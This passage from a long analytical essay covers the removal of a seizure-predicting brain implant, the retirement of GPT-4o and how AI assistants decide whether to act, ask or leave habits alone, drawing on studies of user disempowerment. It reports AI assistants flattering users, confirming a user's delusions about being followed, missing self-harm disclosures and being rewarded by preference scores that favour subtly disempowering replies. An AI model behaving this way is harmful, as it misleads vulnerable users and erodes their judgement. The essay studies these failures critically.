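Leggett clearly lost something useful, but it is harder to say whether she lost part of herself. With gut microbes, the test was whether a substitute could do the same job. For Leggett, that would mean giving her another device that predicted seizures equally well, waiting a few months while it learned her patterns, and asking whether she felt whole again. She seems to have expected that she wouldn't, since *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) quotes her as saying that she had lost a part of her that "could never be replaced". No one had a second device to offer, so this was never tested.

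A third possibility seems the most likely. The article reports that before the implant she had never had a self she could trust. Being able to trust herself may have been what made her who she was, and the device may only have sustained it. If so, the device was replaceable in principle, but removing it without a replacement still took away part of who she was.

Tubig and Gilbert add the testimony of a man with quadriplegia whose implant let him move his right arm and hand again. He said that losing such a device after believing it was permanent would be almost as traumatic as his spinal injury, and he spoke of losing one's identity again. His testimony is weaker evidence than Leggett's because he had always known his own device was temporary, so he was imagining other people's situation. He also mentioned identity only after the interviewer had said that some patients "find themselves" with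 a device.

### Did removing it violate her rights?

Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, argue that removing a participant's implant may have infringed her rights. They report that the implant gave her new abilities to act and a sense of continuity, and that removing it caused lasting trauma. In their view, she was "robbed" of those abilities, which is potential evidence of an infringement.

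They are probably referring to the right to mental integrity, which protects people's minds from unwanted interference. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* traces it to the American Convention on Human Rights and, more recently, the European Charter of Fundamental Rights. Lawyers have not yet worked out exactly what the right covers.

One way to extend it to an implant relies on the extended mind thesis, the philosophical view that objects outside the brain can be part of someone's mind if she uses them in the right way. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* notes that permanent brain implants are prime candidates for being part of the mind in this sense. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, apply the thesis to Leggett's case, along with the rival view that the mind stays inside the head. According to Zhao and Lin's summary, Cassinadri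 and Ienca argue that taking the device away severed part of her mind, because she was permanently connected to it, trusted it and depended on it.

The argument doesn't really depend on the thesis, because if removal left Leggett with lasting trauma, it interfered with her mental life regardless of where the boundary of her mind lies. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz similarly thinks that existing rights already protect people against the main threats from brain technology.

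A defender of the removal can reply that trial participants agree to it in advance, and that nobody should live with an unsupported device in her skull. The second point is strong. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 publications on removing neural implants. In 83% of them, medical complications were a reason for removing all or part of the device, with infection mentioned most often. Reported infection rates ran from 1.6% to 46.7%. Hardware faults, such as broken cables and sudden battery failure, were a reason for removing or repairing a device in 44% of the publications, many of which also cited medical complications. With NeuroVista gone, Leggett would have faced these problems without the people who understood the device.

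This explains why Leggett couldn't keep the implant in 2013, but not why nobody had arranged support for it in 2010. A person with a pacemaker can get help at any hospital with a cardiology service. Surgeons still needed Leggett's consent for the second operation, but by then the alternative was to keep an implant that no one would maintain.

Removing a device isn't always the safe choice. Vooijs and colleagues describe a few people with Parkinson's disease who nearly died after surgeons took out their deep brain stimulation systems, because their symptoms returned so violently. They also mention a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose stimulator did nothing for her compulsions but made her noticeably happier. She asked to keep it on, though a clinic that looked only at her compulsions would have called it useless.

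### Does the original agreement still bind?

Zhao and Lin's paper, published in June 2026, addresses the defender's other point, that participants agreed. That March, China had become the first country to approve an invasive BCI for routine clinical use, and Zhao and Lin were worried about what would happen to patients later.

They distinguish whether a participant's consent was valid when she gave it from whether her consent to removal still has authority after she has lived with the device. The first can be true without the second. Leggett may have understood everything anyone could have told her in 2010 and still not have known what she was agreeing to give up.

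That ignorance is typical of any transformative experience, and Zhao and Lin accept that a mastectomy or a first child can involve it too. They think an implant differs because what she agreed to has changed. She consented to the removal of equipment, but the surgeon now proposes to remove something connected to her brain that she acts through and may experience as herself. In an earlier interview study, a woman who controlled a robotic arm with a BCI stopped saying that she moved the robotic arm and began saying "I moved my arm".

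People can sometimes bind their future selves, as patients with bipolar disorder do when they write directives for their next episode, but those directives are meant for a time when the patient can't decide. Leggett could decide, and doctors don't normally enforce an old instruction against a capable patient who has changed her mind. Zhao and Lin seem right about this. Her current decision gives her a strong claim that nobody should take the device out against her will, but a weaker claim that somebody must maintain it forever.

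They propose a procedure for ethics committees and researchers:

1. **Integration.** Find out whether the patient depends on the device or experiences it as part of herself. If neither is true, follow the trial's usual plan.
2. **Safety.** Weigh the risks of leaving it in against the harm of taking it out, including grief and depression. If leaving it in poses a serious risk that no one can manage, removal may be necessary, with psychological support.
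3. **Preference.** Ask what she wants now, and give a capable patient's clear answer substantial weight. If she is torn, offer time and counseling. If she can't decide, someone who knows her values should help.
4. **Support.** Check who will replace batteries, update software, watch for problems and take responsibility.
5. **Decision.** If she wants to keep the device and this is safe and feasible, let her, and review the decision regularly. If it is unsafe or infeasible, remove it, acknowledge the loss and look for alternatives.

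Some signs of integration in the first step are weak. One is that the user blames herself when the device makes a mistake, though a driver who scrapes a gate also blames herself without thinking the car is part of her. Distress at the thought of removal is better evidence that removal would hurt, but it doesn't establish integration, because people also feel distress at the thought of losing a house.

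The procedure probably wouldn't have saved Leggett's device. She would have passed the first three steps but failed the fourth, because the company was out of money. She would have received counseling, which is a real improvement, but the device would still have been removed. To change the outcome, someone has to settle the fourth step before the device is implanted, for example by making the sponsor set aside money for several years of maintenance. Zhao and Lin cite researchers who want funders and regulators to require such plans.

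They also want researchers to ask for consent again when the patient can use the device reliably, when she reports that it has affected her life or sense of self, as the trial nears its end, and whenever she says she wants to keep it or have it removed. Patients who left the study would no longer automatically lose the implant. They estimate that this would add three or four reviews per patient over several years, a small burden compared with brain surgery. The reviews would also help people like Galvin, who told a journalist during the trial that her life was fine when it wasn't, and who felt that nobody at NeuroVista took her complaints seriously.

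They list several drawbacks to their default of keeping an integrated device: infection becomes more likely with time, the manufacturer may close, and an old implant can get in the way of a better one. But current incentives favor removal. In China's Hubei province, the official price list sets a fee of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive BCI, with no matching arrangement for keeping one.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

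A company can withdraw software from all its users at once, without surgery. GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), which supplies most of the dates here.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI released GPT-4o |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reversed an update that had made it too flattering |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 replaced it, and most users lost access |
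| Within days | OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers |
| September 2025 | OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had picked |
| January 29, 2026 | OpenAI announced its retirement |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT |

In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred its conversational style. It said it was now retiring the model for good because few people used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports the company's figure that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The percentage understates demand if the total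 includes free users, who had lost access in August.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the model would remain available through the API, the service that lets programmers build on OpenAI's models. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that month that some users were trying to make their own replacements. But Wu found that the latest dated version OpenAI kept in the API was from November 2024. On February 17 the company also removed the API version that had tracked later changes in ChatGPT. So users could still reach a version of GPT-4o, but perhaps not the one they had talked to throughout 2025.

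### What users said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025. About 13% described practical dependence, such as a business built around the model's habits. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 6% did both. Most posts fit none of the study's categories. The full sample came from only 381 accounts, so a few prolific people could have shifted the percentages.

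Other studies have found different rates of attachment, depending on whom they looked at and how they counted. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages, written between August 2025 and March 2026. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its way of responding, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 11% mentioned personal support or a history of working together. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family, sorted the posts. Wu has so far checked only the sorting of reasons, on 200 posts.

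People who post under a protest hashtag aren't typical users, and they write for an audience. These studies show what some users felt strongly enough to say in public, but not what share of GPT-4o's users felt it.

Another difference is that Leggett described losing part of herself, while most of the attached users in Lai's study described losing someone else, a friend or a partner. One wrote of a named companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wished for a chance to say goodbye. For many of these users, bereavement seems a better comparison than explantation, since a widow may be devastated without thinking that her husband was part of her own makeup. A few may be closer to Leggett. If a man spent a year of nightly conversations working out how to describe his own life, losing the model could also disturb his narrative identity.

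Companion apps had caused similar grief before. In 2023 the company behind Replika, an app whose users create an AI friend or partner, removed erotic role-play. Lai describes research in which users equated the sudden change with their companion's death. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) cite a Harvard Business School study in which about 37% of Replika users called their companion a partner, and users reported loss and betrayal after an update changed its behavior.

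When another app, Soulmate, shut down, Jaime Banks found that some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service, while others mourned it as a death. The difference depended partly on what they thought the companion was. Someone who thinks of it as a personality that can be written down may be able to move it, but that won't work for someone who thinks it was that particular model. To her, a newer model may seem like a stranger offered in place of the companion she lost.

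### The case for withdrawal

A person can be attached to something that harms her, and protecting it because of that attachment would be wrongful retention. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. The most serious accusations concern companion chatbots and young people. Keeman and Keeman recount that Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, banned everyone under 18 in October 2025, after lawsuits alleged that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. The allegations concern another company's product, but they show what is at stake if a trusted chatbot handles a crisis badly.

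Keeman and Keeman tested how GPT-4o handled such moments. They ran 14 scripted conversations five times each with three models and scored every reply from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The gap between the models was larger than the averages suggest when a child began to disclose self-harm. GPT-4o's score for noticing the crisis was 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. That is a good reason not to leave GPT-4o as a lonely teenager's main confidant. But GPT-5-mini gave riskier advice, notably about panic attacks, and the models' overall scores didn't differ significantly.

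The paper goes too far in concluding that users were wrong to think the newer models had lost their empathy. Another language model scored the conversations on the researchers' own platform, and each conversation was a ten-message script with no earlier history between user and model. A stranger might find the two models equally kind, while someone who had talked to one of them for a year might find the other cold.

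The protests are weak evidence that GPT-4o was good for people, because a model that flattered its users and made them dependent would have produced protests too. The protests are better evidence that sudden removal hurts. Naito adds that companies should measure attachment early, because it makes later safety changes harder.

### How the two cases compare

| | Leggett's BCI | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
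| Function lost | Warnings that let her prevent seizures | Help with work, a familiar manner, company |
| Alternatives | No equivalent device, and drugs alone had failed | Many other chatbots, though some users found none equivalent |
| Reversibility | Needs more surgery and a company to supply the device | Easy while OpenAI keeps the model |
| Evidence that removal did harm | Detailed interviews with one person over six years | Thousands of posts from people who chose to protest |
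| Evidence that keeping it does harm | Infection and hardware failure, well documented for similar implants | Missed crises in a test, and allegations about similar products |

Leggett had more to lose than a typical GPT-4o user and fewer ways to replace what she lost, but her device was also much harder to keep. OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for programmers after February 2026, so it could have kept offering it in ChatGPT. Low use was a fairly weak reason to cut off the people who relied on the model most. The risk to vulnerable users was a stronger reason, but it would have justified restricting some conversations or users before removing the model for everybody.

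How a withdrawal should proceed depends most on whether it can be reversed. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, saw the reaction and restored it within days. That was chaotic, but it means a company can try a withdrawal and learn from it, whereas a surgeon who removes the last working device of its kind cannot try again.

### Steps for withdrawing something

Notice should begin before the person starts to depend on the thing. A trial participant needs to know how long support will last and who will pay if the company fails, and a chatbot's users should know that its models are temporary. Later, people need enough warning to act on it. OpenAI gave about two weeks before the final retirement, which is long enough to finish a project or say goodbye but often too short to find a therapist. Notice doesn't remove the need for other help. The man with quadriplegia knew from the start that his implant was temporary,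 but said he still couldn't prepare for losing it.

Reassessment means asking what the person now uses the thing for, what would happen without it, and whether it is harming them. The six interviews show why one policy for everyone would be a mistake. Patient 4, who ignored the warnings, could give up the device easily. Patient 3 should have been able to give it up sooner. The team needed to look hard for a way to let Leggett keep it. A chatbot company can't interview every user, but it can invite people to say how much they rely on a model. Naito suggests it could also look for signs such as sustained daily use, without reading what anyone wrote.

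The answers should determine the replacement. A novelist who used GPT-4o for ideas may need only her old prompts and some time to adapt them. A man who talked to it because he had no one else might do better with a weekly phone call from a volunteer than with a warmer chatbot, and he might want both. Lai proposes archives and ways to carry parts of a relationship to another model, which would help users who think of their companion as portable. If nothing can replace the main function, smaller ones may still be replaceable. Leggett had valued baking and showering safely, and an occupational therapist could have helped with that even when no one could predict her seizures.

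**Tapering** lets the person find out what the loss is like while she can still go back. For a seizure-warning implant, doctors could first turn off the warnings temporarily, under supervision, and leave the electrodes in place. If she copes badly, they can turn the warnings back on and look for a better plan before operating. There is no time for this if an infection has reached the brain. With a Parkinson's stimulator, suddenly losing stimulation can itself be dangerous, so the team would need to plan medication and monitoring in advance.

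For a chatbot, the equivalent is a period when both the old and new models are available. Naito recommends a short one, with a gradual rollout. OpenAI already does something like this for organizations, giving them access to select older models for a limited time while they adapt to new ones (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). Someone who has lost a confidant has at least as strong a claim to an overlap as an office with unfinished projects.

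Even when a company withdraws a model gradually, it should fix dangerous faults at once. If the model misses signs of suicide, for example, the company can send those conversations to a safer model. OpenAI's switching did roughly this, and many users hated it. In Wu's collection, 5,746 posts objected to changes in how the model behaved, including this kind of switching. Their complaint about switching was reasonable, since being moved to a different model in the middle of a painful conversation is itself a small withdrawal. It would be less of a shock if users were told beforehand when switches will happen, and told again when one does.

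Follow-up has to reach people who don't complain. Nobody asked Leggett about the removal for two years, and Gilbert sometimes stops hearing from trial patients whose results were poor. The team should contact everyone after a few weeks and again after several months, and compare their answers with what they said at the reassessment. A man who no longer mentions his chatbot may have made friends or stopped talking to anyone. The company should keep a working copy of the old model until it knows which, so that it can still offer to bring the model back.

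## Deciding when an AI assistant should act, ask or leave alone

An AI assistant that manages someone's sleep, email and calendar could make dozens of small changes to her life in a month, and no ethics committee will review them. For each one, the assistant can make the change, ask her first, or leave things as they are.

### A rule with invented numbers

Suppose a sleep app can move a user's bedtime earlier by dimming her lights and holding back her messages. It has recorded that she is awake at 3 a.m. most nights. For most people this is a bad habit, but she might be a novelist who does her best writing then. The numbers below are invented.

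Say there is a 5% chance that the late nights are constitutive of who she is. If they aren't, ending them is worth 10 points to her. If they are, ending them costs her 500. Leaving her alone scores 0, and acting without asking has an expected value of

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 500 = 9.5 − 25 = −15.5.

So the app shouldn't act, even though it would be right about 19 users in 20.

Asking costs 1 point in time and annoyance. Suppose users answer correctly 90% of the time, whichever the truth is, and the app acts only when a user says she could do without the late nights. The expected value is then

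0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 500 − 1 = 8.55 − 2.5 − 1 = 5.05.

Asking is clearly the best choice here. Keeping the other numbers fixed and changing only the probability gives a simple rule.

| Chance that the trait is constitutive | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.4% | Act |
| About 0.4% to 13.6% | Ask |
| Above about 13.6% | Leave alone |

Correcting a typing error usually belongs in the top row. The assistant should leave traits in the bottom row alone rather than ask about them, because one answer in ten is wrong, and wrong answers do more damage when the trait is more likely to be constitutive. The middle row, where asking is best, would cover a wider range if answers were more reliable. When a trait has a 5% chance of being constitutive, users have to answer correctly at least 75% of the time for asking to be better than leaving the trait alone.

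No app will have exact values for these numbers. The 5% might come from surveys of people who are awake at three, but the 500 is much harder to find, since a record of behavior doesn't show which parts of it someone values and which are mistakes. The choice isn't very sensitive to the 500, though. At 5%, asking is the best of the three options for any loss between about 43 and 1,510 points.

### A trial she can end

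The app could instead move her bedtime for two weeks and then let her choose. Suppose a user whose late nights are constitutive loses 20 points if she switches back afterward and the full 500 if she doesn't. If 90% of such users switch back, their average loss is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 500 = 68. Assuming that everyone with a mere bad habit keeps the new bedtime, the trial is worth 9.5 − 0.05 × 68 = 6.1. That is a little better than asking, because she finds out what the change is like before she decides.

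The calculation assumes that the novelist can still tell what she has lost. Two weeks of good sleep might leave her cheerful, out of the habit of writing, and no longer caring much about her book. If only 20% of users like her switch back, the average loss is 404 and the trial is worth 9.5 − 20.2 = −10.7. If none of them do, it is worth −15.5, the same as if the app had never offered a choice. At least 65% of them have to switch back for the trial to be better than leaving them alone.

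Nora's stimulator raised the same worry, but an assistant may be able to change the person who judges it just by talking with them. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people came to see their own personalities as more like that of a chatbot they were talking to, mostly without noticing. An assistant that chatted with the novelist every evening of the trial might have a similar effect.

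She can protect herself to some extent by saying beforehand what would count as failure, such as finishing fewer than ten pages in the two weeks, which she can check whatever mood she is in. She could also go back to her old hours for a week before deciding, so that she considers the change from both sides.

Asking first and then running a trial with those who agree does better still. It is worth 8.55 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 68 − 1 = 7.21 if users who gave a wrong answer are as likely as the others to switch back. They may be less likely to, because a woman who doesn't know what her nights mean to her may also be slow to miss them.

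### Asking what someone values for its own sake

Applying the rule requires knowing which parts of a person make them who they are, and people who design software don't agree on what to look for. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, identifies six framings of the self. Researchers have still tried several practical methods, and the most direct is a better interview.

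In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) define a value as a criterion for choosing that isn't merely a means to something else. If you are picking a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, you want it to be open and to let you talk closely, but you care only about the closeness for its own sake. They call such criteria constitutive, because the person sees attending to them as part of living well. A criterion can be constitutive in this sense without being part of who someone is, since most people could lose their taste for quiet restaurants and still be themselves.

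A chatbot running on GPT-4 does the interviewing:

1. It asks what the person pays attention to when she makes a certain kind of choice.
2. If she answers with a slogan or a rule, it asks what good thing the rule is there to protect.
3. If she is stuck, it asks for a story from her own life, or about someone she admires.
4. It checks that each criterion matters to her in itself, and writes a short "values card" that she can edit.

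This could help with the woman in the choir, whose record of evenings fitted several explanations equally well. If she stays home mainly to rest her voice, she can say so in one sentence.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, chosen to match the country in age, sex and politics. Each person picked one of three awkward questions a user might ask ChatGPT, such as a Christian girl's question about a possible abortion, and said what it should consider in replying. About 97% ended up with a card, including people who had begun with slogans like "Abortion is murder". Afterward, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well.

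That is encouraging, but people also accepted o4-mini's drafts of their wedding vows as in their own style, so approving a card doesn't make it accurate. The participants also described how they would advise a stranger, which may differ from what they would refuse to give up themselves. The study didn't compare the cards with anything people later did.

I expect such interviews to go wrong most often with things that began as a means to an end. Rita Leggett got her implant to warn her of seizures in time to take medication, so a chatbot looking for what she valued for its own sake might well have left it off her card. Asking whether anything else could take its place would help.

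The study's use of stories is more worrying for this purpose. GPT-4 wrote stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. The prompts were meant to make the move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people. A sleep app could use a similar story to persuade the novelist that going to bed at eleven is part of growing up.

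### Predicting the answer

When a patient is unconscious, doctors usually ask a relative what she would have chosen, and relatives are often wrong. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that their accuracy rarely exceeds 68%. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says they do no better than chance. These claims conflict less than they seem to if most patients want the same thing, because someone who always guessed the most common choice could then be right 68% of the time without knowing the patient.

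Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting a patient's choice from surveys of people with similar demographic characteristics. Critics objected that this ignores the patient's own reasons. To address this objection, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend predicting her choice with a language model trained further on her own writing and other information about her. They haven't yet finished and tested a detailed prototype.

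The nearest thing to one came, as they point out, from two of their critics, Starke and Jox, and colleagues. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used the sort of information found in health records, and a third used more information about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the person's partner, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

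With the sleep app's invented numbers, acting on a prediction that was right 70.6% of the time would be worth 6.71 − 7.35 = −0.64, slightly worse than leaving the user alone, even with nothing subtracted for making the prediction. But when an unconscious patient's heart stops, her doctors must either try to restart it or let her die. Neither choice is a safe default, so a predictor only has to do better than her relatives at predicting what she would want.

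Studies suggest that language models can predict people's preferences, but not always reliably. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a model built from interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. People's own answers two weeks apart do not score much higher on the same measure. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), a conference study of GPT-4, the program at first sometimes predicted answers to the wrong questions. The researchers fixed this by rewriting their prompts, but warn that results can still depend on the prompt and on how the data are arranged.

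*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a personalized predictor is unnecessary if the patient left messages about what she would want, because her doctors can read them. If she didn't, the program has to rely on what similar people want, and its fluent answer may hide this. I think the second point is right. But finding one relevant remark in ten years of email at short notice is harder than the first point implies, though a program that found the remark and showed it to the family would be better than one that only gave an answer.

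Such predictions are also very hard to check. The patient may die, and Earp and colleagues note that if she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. Researchers can test the program on healthy people's answers to imagined cases, but a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* found that roughly 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways nobody predicted. Thin records are another common cause of failure. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, medical records often contain too little about what marginalized patients want, so the program may have the least information about the patients whom doctors already understand badly.

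An assistant can ask its user, so a prediction needn't replace her answer. Two commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggested using the predictor to fill in a patient's advance directive while she can still correct it. An assistant could likewise predict which habits a user would hate to lose, and ask about those first. It should get her answer before showing her the prediction, because otherwise she may just agree with it.

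### Penalizing lost options

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, start from the problem that can ruin a trial. A system that tries to give people what they want can succeed by changing what they want. They argue that designers should score agency, roughly people's power to control their present and future goals, separately from how well the system satisfies them. In its simplest form, the assistant would maximize

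benefit − *λ* × (loss of agency),

where *λ* sets how heavily a loss of agency counts.

Mitelut and colleagues draw their evidence from simulations in which a program that learns by trial and error recommends actions to a simulated person. The program never lies to or coerces the person, but it could still change their goals drastically, even when its influence on their values was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The researchers tentatively suggest a fixed limit on that influence, much like the one Kanwal and Tran propose. The simulations show that such drift can happen, but not how far real people would drift.

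They also want AI systems to do more of the judging, because people can feel in control when they aren't. That feeling is unreliable, but an assistant that assessed its own effect on a user's agency would be judging its own work, and estimating the future agency of many people at once would take a great deal of computing.

Counting the options someone has is an unreliable measure of agency because it can miss a real loss and can treat a deliberate commitment as a loss. The sleep app leaves the novelist free to stay up late, so her options haven't changed even if she has lost her writing because she no longer wants to stay up. A man with bipolar disorder who signs a self-binding directive gives up options on purpose, and the penalty for reducing options would discourage an assistant from helping him write it.

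| Method | Evidence so far | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Interview about what matters in itself | 89.1% of 500 people felt well represented | Dismisses something that began as a means |
| Prediction of the person's choice | Up to 70.6% right about resuscitation | Relies on thin or outdated records |
| Penalty for lost agency | Simulations | Misses a lost wish, or counts a chosen commitment as harm |

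An assistant could reasonably combine the three approaches by using a prediction to choose a question, asking it in an interview, and limiting its own influence so that it doesn't shape the answer.

### What developers ask of their assistants

Companies have mostly trained assistants on human ratings of their replies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now often add training data generated from a written description of how the model should behave. Anthropic's description is its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's is the Model Spec.

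Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but if she has said she wants to improve, doing everything for her would be a mistake. Claude may also give someone emotional support while showing that it cares whether they have other people to turn to. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly directs the assistant to support users' ties with other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional dependence.

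These seem like good aims, but asking what a user would endorse on reflection appeals to a slightly idealized version of her, which works best in easy cases. The programmer who wants working code would obviously approve. It is much less clear what Nora would endorse, or what a lonely man who has talked to a chatbot every night for a year would endorse.

### What 1.5 million conversations showed

Sharma and colleagues studied what users and an assistant actually do, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

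The ratings covered three ways a conversation might disempower someone. She might come to believe something false, hand over her moral judgments, or hand over decisions and actions that ought to express her values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. A sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars because he has GPS is just as able to live by his values.

A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user expressing regret.

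| What the ratings showed | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software | Under 1% |

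The severe cases are rare, but 0.076% of a hundred million conversations a day would be 76,000. In some of the worst, the assistant told users "CONFIRMED" when they described being followed by conspirators. It agreed with what the user already suspected more often than it made things up.

The cases most relevant to whether an assistant should act or ask involved personal messages. Users asked what to say to a partner or an ex, Claude wrote the whole message, and they sent it. Some regretted it at once. They wrote that they should have listened to their intuition, or that "It wasn't me," almost the same words a deep brain stimulation patient had used. Asking for permission wouldn't have helped these users, because they had requested the message. It would have been better to ask what they wanted the other person to know.

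The figures are rough. The Claude model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is weak evidence of accuracy, because a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The study also covers a single assistant and looks at each conversation separately, so the 0.018% leaves out a woman who sent a message, lost a friend over it and never mentioned it to Claude again. But much of what counts as potential may do no harm, since a patient who defers to a good doctor is in a similar position.

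In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June. New Claude models came out around that time, but the people giving ratings may also have changed or grown more willing to confide. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

### Short-term approval can reward the wrong thing

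Users in that sample gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to conversations where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. The thumbs-up rate fell below average only where users had acted against their values or accepted a moral judgment that wasn't theirs, and those conversations often included regret. So users mostly give a thumbs-down for harm they have already noticed.

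Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training in place of a human rater. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over, sampled 32 replies to each, and had the preference model score them. Choosing replies by score didn't much change how common disempowering ones were. That is better than one would expect from raw approval, but training on those scores wouldn't fix the problem.

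The program that labeled the replies sometimes passed one reply and failed another with identical advice because the first had added something like "but you know best". An assistant trained on those labels might learn to say this often while still making people's decisions for them.

Denton and colleagues use the term alignment myopia for the general problem that developers train on what users like in the moment and assume it will be good for them later. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made the work faster at first but gradually eroded the doctors' expertise. Their article mostly surveys other people's findings, and they acknowledge that training isn't the only cause of these harms. But together with the thumbs-up data, it is a good reason not to treat approval as an answer in the act, ask or leave rule. If users approve more when something has gone wrong, their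 approval may easily fall short of the 75% accuracy that asking needs.

The natural remedy is to measure effects over months. Companies that run recommender systems have tried this, but Denton and colleagues observe that they mostly ended up measuring whether users kept coming back. By that measure, a man who can't get through the day without his assistant would count as a success. A company would learn more from diaries and repeated interviews, but these are expensive to run with millions of people, and it is hard to trace a change in someone's life to one chatbot behavior.

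A company can also overcorrect. If it ignores what users say they like, it has to decide for itself what is good for them, and Denton and colleagues accept that people and cultures disagree about this. A decent compromise is to judge the assistant by standards each user set earlier. If the novelist asked in January for help finishing her book, the company can ask her in June how the book is going. This doesn't settle what to do if she has sincerely stopped caring about it.

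### Are stated values too shallow to use?

In the Palladium essay *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, Perry (2023), a psychology researcher and executive coach, rejects the whole project of working out what people value so that a machine can pursue it. In her view, the values people can put into words are products of upbringing, social strategy and "not a little trauma", and people who think they fully understand their own values will be surprised by how they behave somewhere new. Her example is a person who keeps choosing abusive partners. If asked what he values, he will talk about feeling safe, loved and protected by someone stronger. An assistant that tried to provide those things as he understands them could find him another abuser.

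This is a strong objection to maximizing what people say they value. The act, ask or leave rule depends less on the accuracy of their answers, because it mainly uses them to stop changes. When the novelist says "don't touch my nights", the app can comply without knowing why. A list of things to leave alone can prevent some serious mistakes even if it is incomplete and a little confused.

A list of what a person wants protected can't prevent every mistake, since whatever she forgot to mention is unprotected. It could also protect something that is hurting her. A man with abusive partners might well list his loyalty to them, and a helper that simply obeyed the list would commit wrongful retention by leaving that loyalty alone.

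Perry prefers a chatbot that asks questions and gives no advice. She imagines Jimmy coming home miserable because a girl didn't laugh at his jokes. The chatbot asks when else he has felt like this and what those occasions have in common. Over time he comes to see the thought "I'm not worth people's time," which he had taken as fact, as the product of a familiar pattern in his thinking.

This idea is appealing, and it might help the man with the abusive partners more than any list would, but it isn't as neutral as she hopes. When the chatbot tells Jimmy that he sounds like someone generalizing from a bad feeling, it is interpreting him, and if he accepts that interpretation he will think differently about himself. Perry admits that the people who train the chatbot will have significant influence. Jimmy is also invented, and many of the real users Sharma and colleagues studied kept asking for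 verdicts. Some would probably find a chatbot that only asked questions annoying and switch to one that answered.

### How much asking is too much?

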